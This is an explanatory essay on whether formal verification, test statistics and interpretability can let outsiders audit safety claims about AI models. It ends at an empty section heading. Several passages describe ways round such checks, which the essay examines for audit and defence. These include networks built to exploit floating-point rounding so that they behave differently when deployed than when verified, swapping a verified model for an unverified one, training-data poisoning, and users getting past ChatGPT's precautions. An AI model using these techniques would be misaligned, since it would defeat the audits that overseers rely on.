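# Legible and verifiable AI safety: can formal verification let outsiders audit advanced AI?

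## What would make an AI safety claim legible and verifiable to outsiders?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers developed these methods for programs and circuits that people design. Some AI researchers want to extend them to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, because their developers make safety claims that almost nobody outside the companies can check.

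Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. A regulator, an insurer or a hospital thinking of buying the system has neither the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) nor the logs of the developer's tests, and often has no staff who could interpret them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list what public information usually leaves out: the exact conditions of a test, whether its results carry over to other settings, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

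### Legible, verifiable, auditable

An AI safety claim is legible when the people outside the developer who must judge it can tell what it asserts, what it assumes, and what would show it false. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates, so safety is neither absolute nor binary. Risk depends on how often harm occurs and how bad it is. The claim "our model is safe" is not legible because it doesn't specify the harm or the tolerated level of risk.

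The claim "No employee reads our customers' conversations" is legible because everyone understands it and knows what would refute it. But a claim is verifiable only when an outsider can check it without relying on the developer's word, and a customer has no way to check this one.

A claim can also be verifiable but hardly legible. A proof written for computers can run to millions of lines, and a machine can confirm every one of them, though no person will ever read them all. This is less of a problem if the statement being proved is short and clear, because an outsider has to understand only what the proof establishes and can leave the machine to check the reasoning. If the statement itself fills hundreds of pages of formal notation, outsiders can verify that it has been proved but can hardly understand what it means.

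A system is auditable when an outside party with suitable access can test claims about it against evidence and report the result. The access may be confidential, as when an auditor inspects test logs under a non-disclosure agreement and publishes only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much the auditor still takes on trust. A system can be auditable even when nobody has made a legible claim about it, but the auditor then has plenty of evidence to examine without a definite claim to test.

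### A program with a spending limit

A small program can show how formal verification works. A household gives the program a payment card and a total limit of 100 dollars. The program stores one number, *s*, the amount spent so far, which starts at 0. When a request to pay *a* dollars arrives, the program adds *a* to *s*. If the sum is 100 or less, it pays and replaces *s* with the sum. Otherwise it rejects the request and leaves *s* unchanged.

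To verify this program, someone first writes a mathematical model of it. In the model, *s* and *a* are whole numbers, *a* is never negative, requests arrive one at a time, and *s* changes only in the way just stated. The specification is that *s* ≤ 100 after any sequence of requests.

The proof goes by induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that no single step can break it. At the start *s* is 0, so the property holds. Now assume it holds before some request. If the program pays, it has confirmed that *s* + *a* ≤ 100, and that sum becomes the new *s*. If the program refuses, *s* does not change. Either way the property still holds afterwards, so these few lines prove it for all of the infinitely many possible sequences of requests.

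A person can follow this proof by reading it. For larger programs, the author writes the proof as a proof certificate, which a program called a proof checker can check without repeating the search that found the proof. Each line must either be an accepted starting point or follow from earlier lines by a named rule, and the checker confirms this line by line. If the author forgot the case in which the program refuses a payment, the checker finds the gap and rejects the proof.

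### Why the checker need not trust the author

A proof takes search to find but not to check. Similarly, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. For programs, the search is for the intermediate facts that the induction needs, and in a large program many of these appear nowhere in the code. Once someone has written them down, the checker's work is routine, although a long certificate can still require a lot of it.

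The author's honesty and competence don't matter, because the conclusion follows if every step in the certificate is valid. This holds even if a rival company, a fraudster or an unreliable AI system produced the certificate.

The outsider still has to trust the checker, especially the kernel, the innermost part that applies the rules. Designers keep the kernel small so that people can inspect it, and anyone who distrusts one kernel can write another and run the same certificate through both. General-purpose tools of this kind, called proof assistants, include Lean, Coq and Isabelle. A contributor to the forum debate *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes them as rich enough to encode all of mathematics. On that view, the obstacle to proofs about AI is not the language of the tools.

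*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) showed how an operating system could use formal proofs to check code from a source it has no reason to trust. The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The supplier then delivers the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient validates the proof without consulting a trusted third party. Advocates of verified AI have roughly this arrangement in mind, with a regulator as the recipient and an AI developer as the supplier. However, Necula and Lee dealt with machine code and with policies that someone could write down exactly.

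### What a clean test record can show

Developers today rely mostly on tests. Bertolino and Strigini note in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. Tests can still put a limit on how often the program fails, and that limit is easy to calculate.

A system with true failure rate *p* passes all *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A system that fails once in every thousand uses would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time, so after 3,000 tests without a failure,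 one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

That is a useful assurance for a surgeon, but an AI model is used far more often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts safety tests of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that handle billions a day. The first two rows below come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory. The first is AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, and the second is the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined.

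| Tests, none failed | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day this still allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last row is out of reach for most purposes, yet the National Academies give its error rate, one in a billion, as a common baseline for a whole safety-critical system, including the safeguards that engineers put around any learned component. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the standard reference for the problem, which predates modern AI by decades.

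Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume independent tests. Test suites often include many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. In Kaur's illustration, 3,000 prompts in groups of 25 related ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1, count as fewer than 900 independent tests, or about 29% of the total. Language models also answer partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small open model's estimated failure rate was near zero when each prompt was sampled only a few times, and rose as the same prompts were repeated.

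The harder assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If they do not, the limit does not apply. Harm may be concentrated in a kind of request that is constant in deployment but almost never appears in the tests, and then even a long record of clean tests is no evidence that the system handles those requests safely. Attackers look for exactly such requests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, and that users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

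Tests are still useful for more common harms. If a harm occurs in one use out of a hundred, 299 clean tests meet the same 95% standard, and most existing suites are larger than that. Kaur also calculates that if a skilled attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. These percentages are invented for illustration, and hardly any laboratory publishes the real ones. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate how likely each query is to draw out a bad answer, then project how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are valuable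 to a developer deciding what to fix, but they assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

A proof has no sampling error. The proof about the spending program covers the one request in a billion as firmly as the ordinary ones, whether the requests come from a careful household or a thief. But a proof concerns only the description of the system, while a test runs the real system, including whatever nobody thought to describe.

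### No line of code to point to

A reader of the spending program can find the line that enforces the limit, but a language model instructed never to spend more than 100 dollars contains no such line. Its behaviour comes from weights, billions in a large model, which an automatic procedure adjusted during training until the outputs fitted the data. No engineer chose the individual values, and no design document explains what each part is for.

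Safety engineering depends on written specifications. Engineers of aircraft and reactors turn requirements into specifications for each component, then verify the components against them. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), on the certification of machine learning in aerospace, explains that learned values do not usually correspond to any physical requirement, so nobody can trace a requirement to lines of code. The National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of the written specification an ordinary component would have. Their study concerns physical systems such as cars and power grids, not chatbots, but it also finds that the scale of the large models on which chatbots run has so far made it virtually impossible to trace or explain their behaviour.

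A trained neural network can still be analyzed mathematically, because its weights are fixed numbers and it computes a definite function of its input. Proving it safe is hard, partly because the proof needs a formal definition of safety. "Harm" is not easy to define formally, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, although theoretical proposals exist. The other difficulty is finding structure in the network that a proof can use. The proof about the spending program was short because a programmer had already written the test *s* + *a* ≤ 100 into the code, but anyone writing a proof about trained weights has to discover whatever regularity training produced.

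### Four questions for the outsider

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a specification, a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. Any of these can fail even if the others are sound, and so can the link between the proof and the product. An outsider who is told that a system has been proved safe therefore needs answers to four questions.

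1. *Does the specification say what matters?* The spending program meets its specification if it refuses every payment, and also if it spends all 100 dollars on something the household never wanted. With AI the gap is usually wider. A developer might prove that a model never outputs any word on a forbidden list, and the model could still give dangerous advice in other words.

2. *Does the mathematical model fit reality?* The proof above allowed whole numbers of any size. Many real programs store them in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647 and anything higher wraps round to a negative number. Once the household has spent 60 dollars, a request for 2,147,483,647 more produces a sum of −2,147,483,589. That is less than 100, so the program pays. Every step of the proof was correct. For an AI system the model must take in the surroundings as well, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask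 that it cover all future effects relevant to the specification, overestimating them where it can.

3. *Is the proof valid?* A proof checker answers this, and it is the only one of the four questions that a machine can settle by itself. The outsider needs the certificate for this purpose. A press release announcing that a certificate exists brings back the developer's word.

4. *Is the thing proved the thing in use?* A developer could prove the program correct with a limit of 100 dollars and run a copy with a limit of 1,000. Less deliberate mismatches are likelier, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A proof does not go out of date in the same way, but it applies only to the exact version that its author analysed, and the outsider needs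 evidence that this version is the one now answering requests.

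## What can be proved about a neural network directly?

Neural network verification means proving a statement about a trained network's outputs for every input in a set, usually an infinite one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general problem for a network Φ that turns *n* numbers into *m* numbers. The user chooses a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that Φ(*x*) lies outside S for every *x* in X. The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies in S, but it often runs out of time before finding either.

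Most of the research concerns local robustness. A network that labels a photograph correctly is locally robust at that photograph if it gives the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most ε in each pixel. Let *x* be the photograph, *y* its correct label, and *f_c*(*x*) the network's score for label *c*. Robustness at *x* requires *f_y*(*x′*) > *f_c*(*x′*) for every other label *c* and every image *x′* whose pixels all lie within ε of those of *x*. The property matters because attackers can often change a network's label by altering pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference.

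*Veriphi* (2026) uses a typical procedure. The program first attacks the network for a few seconds, and a successful attack is a counterexample. If the attacks fail, the program computes a lower bound on the correct label's score over the whole set of images, and an upper bound on every other label's score. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, the network is robust at that photograph. The difficult part is computing bounds that are tight enough.

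### A network with two units

A very small network shows how the bounds work. It takes one number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*). The function relu (short for rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. It holds because one of the two terms is always 0 and the other equals the absolute value of *x*, so the output runs from 0 to 1. A person can see this at once, but a verifier needs a routine that also works on large networks, which contain thousands or millions of such units and can't be checked by eye.

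Interval arithmetic is the routine that needs the least computation. It gives every quantity a lowest and a highest value and works forward through the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. It doesn't give a counterexample either, since an output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bound includes this impossible case because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units having the same input *x*.

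The computed range may be too wide, but it always contains the true one. Such a method is sound, which means that it can fail to prove a true property but can never prove a false one. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that the shape the verifier computes at each step must contain every output the real step could produce. Computer scientists call the general approach abstract interpretation. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that the approach can make "stupid mistakes" when the shapes are too loose, but that it works well in practice.

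Linear bounds keep track of how the output depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu is flat up to 0 and then rises to 1. The line joining its two ends, (*x* + 1)/2, never passes below the graph. So relu(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, and by the same reasoning relu(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, *x* cancels and 1 remains. The output therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property. For a unit whose input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the corresponding line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

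The verifier can choose the lower bound for each unit, because any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph of relu(*z*). If it picks slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, it can prove only that the output is at least *x*, which could be −1. With equal slopes, *x* cancels again and the bound is 0, the true minimum. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, a relative of the procedure used to train networks. Carrying such lines from layer to layer is called bound propagation.

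Several other verifiers use zonotopes, shapes made of a centre and a list of directions, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. A zonotope method writes relu(*x*) as *x*/2 plus an error between 0 and ½, and relu(−*x*) as −*x*/2 plus another such error. When the two are added, the *x*/2 terms cancel, and the range is again 0 to 1.

The verifier can also split the problem. When *x* is 0 or more, the first unit passes *x* on unchanged and the second gives 0, so the output is *x* and lies between 0 and 1. When *x* is 0 or less, the units swap roles and the range is the same. Even interval arithmetic is exact within each half, so splitting at 0 also proves the property. Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier bounds the whole set, splits it if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on the pieces until it has proved the property for all of them or found a counterexample. If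 the property had been "the output never exceeds 0.9", the search would have found a counterexample such as *x* = 1, and anyone could confirm it by running the network once.

### What splitting costs

A unit is undecided if its input can be positive at some points in the set and negative at others. Each undecided unit may need a split, so *k* of them can produce 2*ᵏ* cases. Thirty undecided units allow about a billion cases, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these either-or conditions as the main obstacle, because the rest of such a network consists of linear formulas that standard solvers handle easily. In practice, good bounds decide most units without a split, and one tight bound can settle millions of cases at once.

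Verification probably can't be made fast in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

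The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A or not B or C". If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit relu(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*) gives 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one such unit for each condition, the units sum to 0 exactly when the choice satisfies the whole list. A second sum rules out values between 0 and 1. It uses two units for each letter to add relu(*a*) − relu(2*a* − 1), which is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether both sums can be 0 at once would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

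VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these verifiers, includes 100 networks built on this plan, with up to 100 letters each. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them, so the theorem does not make every instance hard. The theorem is also a milder obstacle than undecidability, since a network with a fixed number of ReLU units has finitely many cases. An outsider needs only one input as a counterexample, but a proof that none exists may have to go through an enormous number of cases. If short proofs always existed, the standard conjecture in complexity theory that NP differs from coNP would be false.

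### From collision avoidance to image recognition

Katz and colleagues tried their method on the prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-warning system for aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks to choose turn advisories. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and it has one output for each of five advisories. A property for such a network might be that it never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. A pilot can read this and judge whether it matters. Because the inputs are physical quantities, the set X covers flight situations, not just slight changes to one recorded example.

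The Reluplex solver handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The ten original properties give 186 separate claims to check across the 45 networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported results for seven tools, and the 2026 competition had 13. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. These networks included image classifiers, the encoded logic puzzles, models that predict how to run a power grid, and small controllers joined to the mathematical certificates their designers had trained with them. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the questions,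 or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In the table below, every guarantee is deterministic, and "settled" means that a tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Network | Weights | Property and input set | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories obey safety rules over ranges of flight states | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 100% |
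| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 network has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet the winning tool settled every question about VGG16, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The percentages also don't measure how robust the networks are. The people who proposed the transformer questions first removed every image for which a simple attack found a counterexample or a simple bound gave a proof, which left only the harder cases.

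Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this training reduces its accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the label is both correct and robust for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than 8/255, which is only about 3% of the brightness scale.

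Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually cannot check a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. Nobody showed any of these answers to be wrong, but the people who proposed the questions warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier, because they filtered out most of the images with counterexamples.

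Proof certificates would resolve the doubt. Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal for the competition, which currently accepts verdicts without them. Researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding system write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months, and the tool settled 3,108 questions with no recorded error. Without a certificate for each proof, an outsider has to trust a large program that perhaps no person has read in full.

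### A guarantee with a confidence level

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer instead of searching for a proof. The result is a new network, called the smoothed network, whose answer tends to change less abruptly as the input changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the standard guarantee for it.

Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer. Let *z*(*p*) be the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. If someone moves the input by a distance *d*, the noisy copies of the old and new inputs still largely overlap, which limits how far the leading answer's probability can fall. In the worst case, it falls to the value whose *z* is *z*(*p*) − *d*/σ. The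 answer still wins if this value is above one half, which is true as long as *d* is less than σ*z*(*p*), the certified radius.

For the two-unit network at *x* = 0, with σ = 0.5, the answer to "is the output at most 1.5?" is yes unless the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so *p* is 99.73%. The corresponding *z* is 2.78 and the radius is 1.39, so the smoothed network's answer is yes for every *x* between −1 and 1. An auditor who could only run the network would have to estimate *p*. In 3,000 runs, the auditor would get about eight "no" answers, which puts *p* above roughly 99.5% with 95% confidence and still gives a radius of about 1.3.

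The method doesn't use the weights, so it works on a network of any size. But the guarantee is statistical, because the estimate of *p* can be wrong by chance, and it covers only the smoothed network. If the original network's output jumped to 5 for *x* between 0.3 and 0.3001, the noisy copies would almost never land there and the vote would still be yes. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold in deployment has to deploy the smoothed network, which takes many runs per question. The certified radius also grows slowly with the number of runs. By the rule of three, 3,000 unanimous runs certify a radius of about 3.1σ, while a million certify only about 4.5σ.

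### Language models

Chatbots run on transformers, which are harder to bound than the networks above. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers mix these lists using weights that depend on the text. This involves multiplying quantities that vary together, which interval arithmetic handles badly. For *x* between −1 and 1, it puts *x* times *x* between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. The results then pass through the softmax function, which involves exponentials and can't be split into a small set of straight pieces.

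Much recent work seeks tighter bounds on these steps, including *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). Memory also limits verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard tools need all the weights and bounding coefficients on one graphics processor. They adapt methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several.

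Text also lacks an obvious notion of a small change, because there is nothing halfway between two words. A verifier can consider every replacement from a list of synonyms, or every set of numbers close to an embedding, though most of those sets correspond to no text. Neither method covers an attacker who can add any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to append 20 tokens, roughly as many as the cases that 300 undecided units can produce.

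The competition's one benchmark about text shows what a proof can cover today. It includes classifiers with about 4,000 weights for two tasks, one of which is to recognise a user asking whether a chatbot is human, while the other concerns harmful medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a point where it doesn't. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases deterministically, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may not match any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, and there is no guarantee that the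 language model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal verification to GPT-2, a complete language model with 124 million weights. It uses deterministic bounds on attention scores to check whether a finding about an attention head on one input still holds when the embeddings change slightly. The experiments cover the first two of the model's twelve layers, with five text samples and 480 such checks at each size of change. In the second layer, a specially designed zonotope certified a meaningful fraction of the checks, while interval arithmetic and standard linear bounds failed. Linear bounds had done better than intervals on small models but did worse on GPT-2. The certified findings describe the model's internal structure and do not constrain the text it writes. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and is far smaller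 than a frontier model.

Other researchers study a model's output rather than its internals. *BEAVER* (2025) verifies deterministically what a language model may write by systematically searching its possible texts and adding up their probabilities. Its rules must be prefix-closed, meaning that once the beginning of a text breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it. "The reply never contains this password" is such a rule. Suppose that, for one prompt, the search has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 70% and forbidden ones with 10%. The remaining 20% could be acceptable or forbidden, so the chance of a forbidden reply is certainly between 10% and 30%. This range has no sampling error, and the size of the model affects only how long each step of the search takes. However, the result holds only for that prompt, and each new prompt needs a new search.

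A different kind of certificate protects against tampering with the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a scheme in which the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on each token. A changed training example affects only one part, so it can switch at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading token to the runner-up narrows the lead by 2, so a lead of at least 2*k* + 1 votes survives any *k* changes. If 60 models vote for one token and 30 for another, no set of 14 changes can reverse the result.

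This guarantee is deterministic and doesn't depend on the size of the models, but the developer must train and run many of them. The paper also uses a weaker property for text, where several words may be equally acceptable. It certifies that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful token or phrase, rather than that every token stays the same, but someone still has to list the harmful phrases.

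Statistical methods extend to larger models more easily. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers probabilistic bounds on safety. Such guarantees depend on where the samples come from, much as test results do. In *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They found that scaling to large models was a persistent problem and listed language models among the subjects for future research.

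### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

The bounds above assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The outsider's second question, whether the mathematical model fits reality, therefore comes up even when no one disputes the input set or the property.

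Suppose a dishonest developer adds a third unit to the small network, so that it computes relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) + relu(1 − ((*M* + 1) − *M*)), where *M* is 100 million. In exact arithmetic the new unit always gives 0, so the proof that the output never exceeds 1.5 still holds. But on a machine that uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and evaluates the innermost parentheses first, *M* + 1 rounds to *M*. The difference (*M* + 1) − *M* is then 0, so the new unit gives 1 and the network's output can reach 2. If the machine instead subtracts *M* from *M* before adding 1, the unit gives 0 again.

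*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors could invalidate the guarantees of existing verifiers, and that someone free to choose the weights could deliberately exploit those errors. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that a verifier can account for its own rounding and still bound only the output that exact arithmetic would give. The user receives the rounded output of a particular machine, which may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that guarantees about the deployed network are considerably harder to compute.

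If the supplier is honest, a safety margin will often be enough, because ordinary rounding errors are small. For example, the proof that the two-unit network stays below 1 leaves a margin of 0.5 before 1.5. But a dishonest supplier can choose weights that magnify the errors, and formal proof appealed to outsiders because it would hold even if the supplier were dishonest. One remedy is to model the deployed arithmetic exactly, including the order of operations. Another is to run networks on whole numbers, which removes floating-point rounding.

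Since 2026 the competition's organisers have run every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of one program, with no tolerance on the input. If the output misses the required range by less than 0.0001, the tool that proposed it keeps its points, but the result does not count against a rival that claims to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise and say that the validity of such borderline counterexamples still depends on the implementation.

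### The missing formula

A proof needs a precisely stated property, which faster verifiers and exact models of the hardware would not supply. To specify local robustness, the user needs only an example, a distance and a label. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write down ranges of speed and angle together with a forbidden advisory. To prove that a chatbot will not deceive its users, someone would have to define the set of deceptive replies mathematically. Whether a reply deceives depends on the facts, on what the listener already believes and, on most accounts, on what the speaker intends. Help for an attacker is no easier to define, since the same paragraph of chemistry may give a skilled attacker the one missing step but be useless to a beginner. Nobody has a formula that picks out either kind of reply from all possible strings of tokens.

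Proving that a network is robust doesn't establish these properties, because it only shows that nearby inputs get the same answer. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon however the request is worded is robust. In language, a small edit should also sometimes change the answer, such as adding "not" to a question about which medicines are safe to combine.

A developer could train a second network to score replies for harm and define the unsafe set S as all replies that score above some threshold. This definition would be a formula, so a verifier could in principle work with it. The proof would show that the model never produces a reply that the second network flags. An attacker would then look for harmful replies that the second network misses, and a regulator would have to accept several million learned weights as the definition of harm.

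## Does understanding a model's internals make proofs feasible?

A proof that treats a network as a black box has to cover the possible inputs case by case, but an explanation of how the network works can make the proof much shorter. For example, the two-unit network of the last section computes the absolute value of *x*. Someone who notices this can prove in one line, without splitting into cases, that its output stays below 1.5 for *x* between −1 and 1.

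Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithm the network has learned. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's guiding belief is that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to turn such explanations into proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has about 8,300 weights and one attention layer with a single head. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

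The explanation of these models is simple. The attention head gives each of the four numbers about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts about 53% of its attention on the 50. If the other three numbers were 40, the 50 would get nearly all of it. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does a path through the model that bypasses the head.

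Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and they proved that the bound holds for any model of this design. A complete proof consists of that general argument plus a record of running the program on one particular model. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Because of the general argument, a mistaken explanation of how the model works can make the bound low but can't make it false.

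They devised 102 of these proof strategies. The longest runs the model on every sequence. A much shorter one, which they call cubic, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that a model handles 50, 12, 31, 7, they only need to check simpler sequences that keep 50 as the largest number and 7 as the last and contain at most one other number, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. The other 100 avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by treating parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about each.

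| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic: at most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: parts treated separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, parts combined more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest approximation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

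The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the operations by only a further factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

The first two sub-cubic rows differ in how they add up worst cases. Suppose one part of the model depends on the largest and last numbers, and another part depends on the largest number and some third number. The crude method finds the worst value of each part separately, so the largest number may be 50 in one part and 20 in the other. This is the same kind of error as letting *x* be 1 and −1 at once in interval arithmetic. The better method first moves whatever depends only on the largest number into a single part, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

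Better explanations also gave tighter bounds when the length of the proof stayed the same. Many of the shorter proofs replace the table that determines attention with a simpler one, in which attention depends only on the size of each number. The bounds were tightest for the models whose real tables were closest to this simplification.

Even the cubic proof leaves a gap that is large for a safety claim. The average model gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, but the proof cannot rule out errors on about 790,000. A claim that a system fails less than once in a billion uses would need a gap tens of millions of times smaller.

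### Structureless noise

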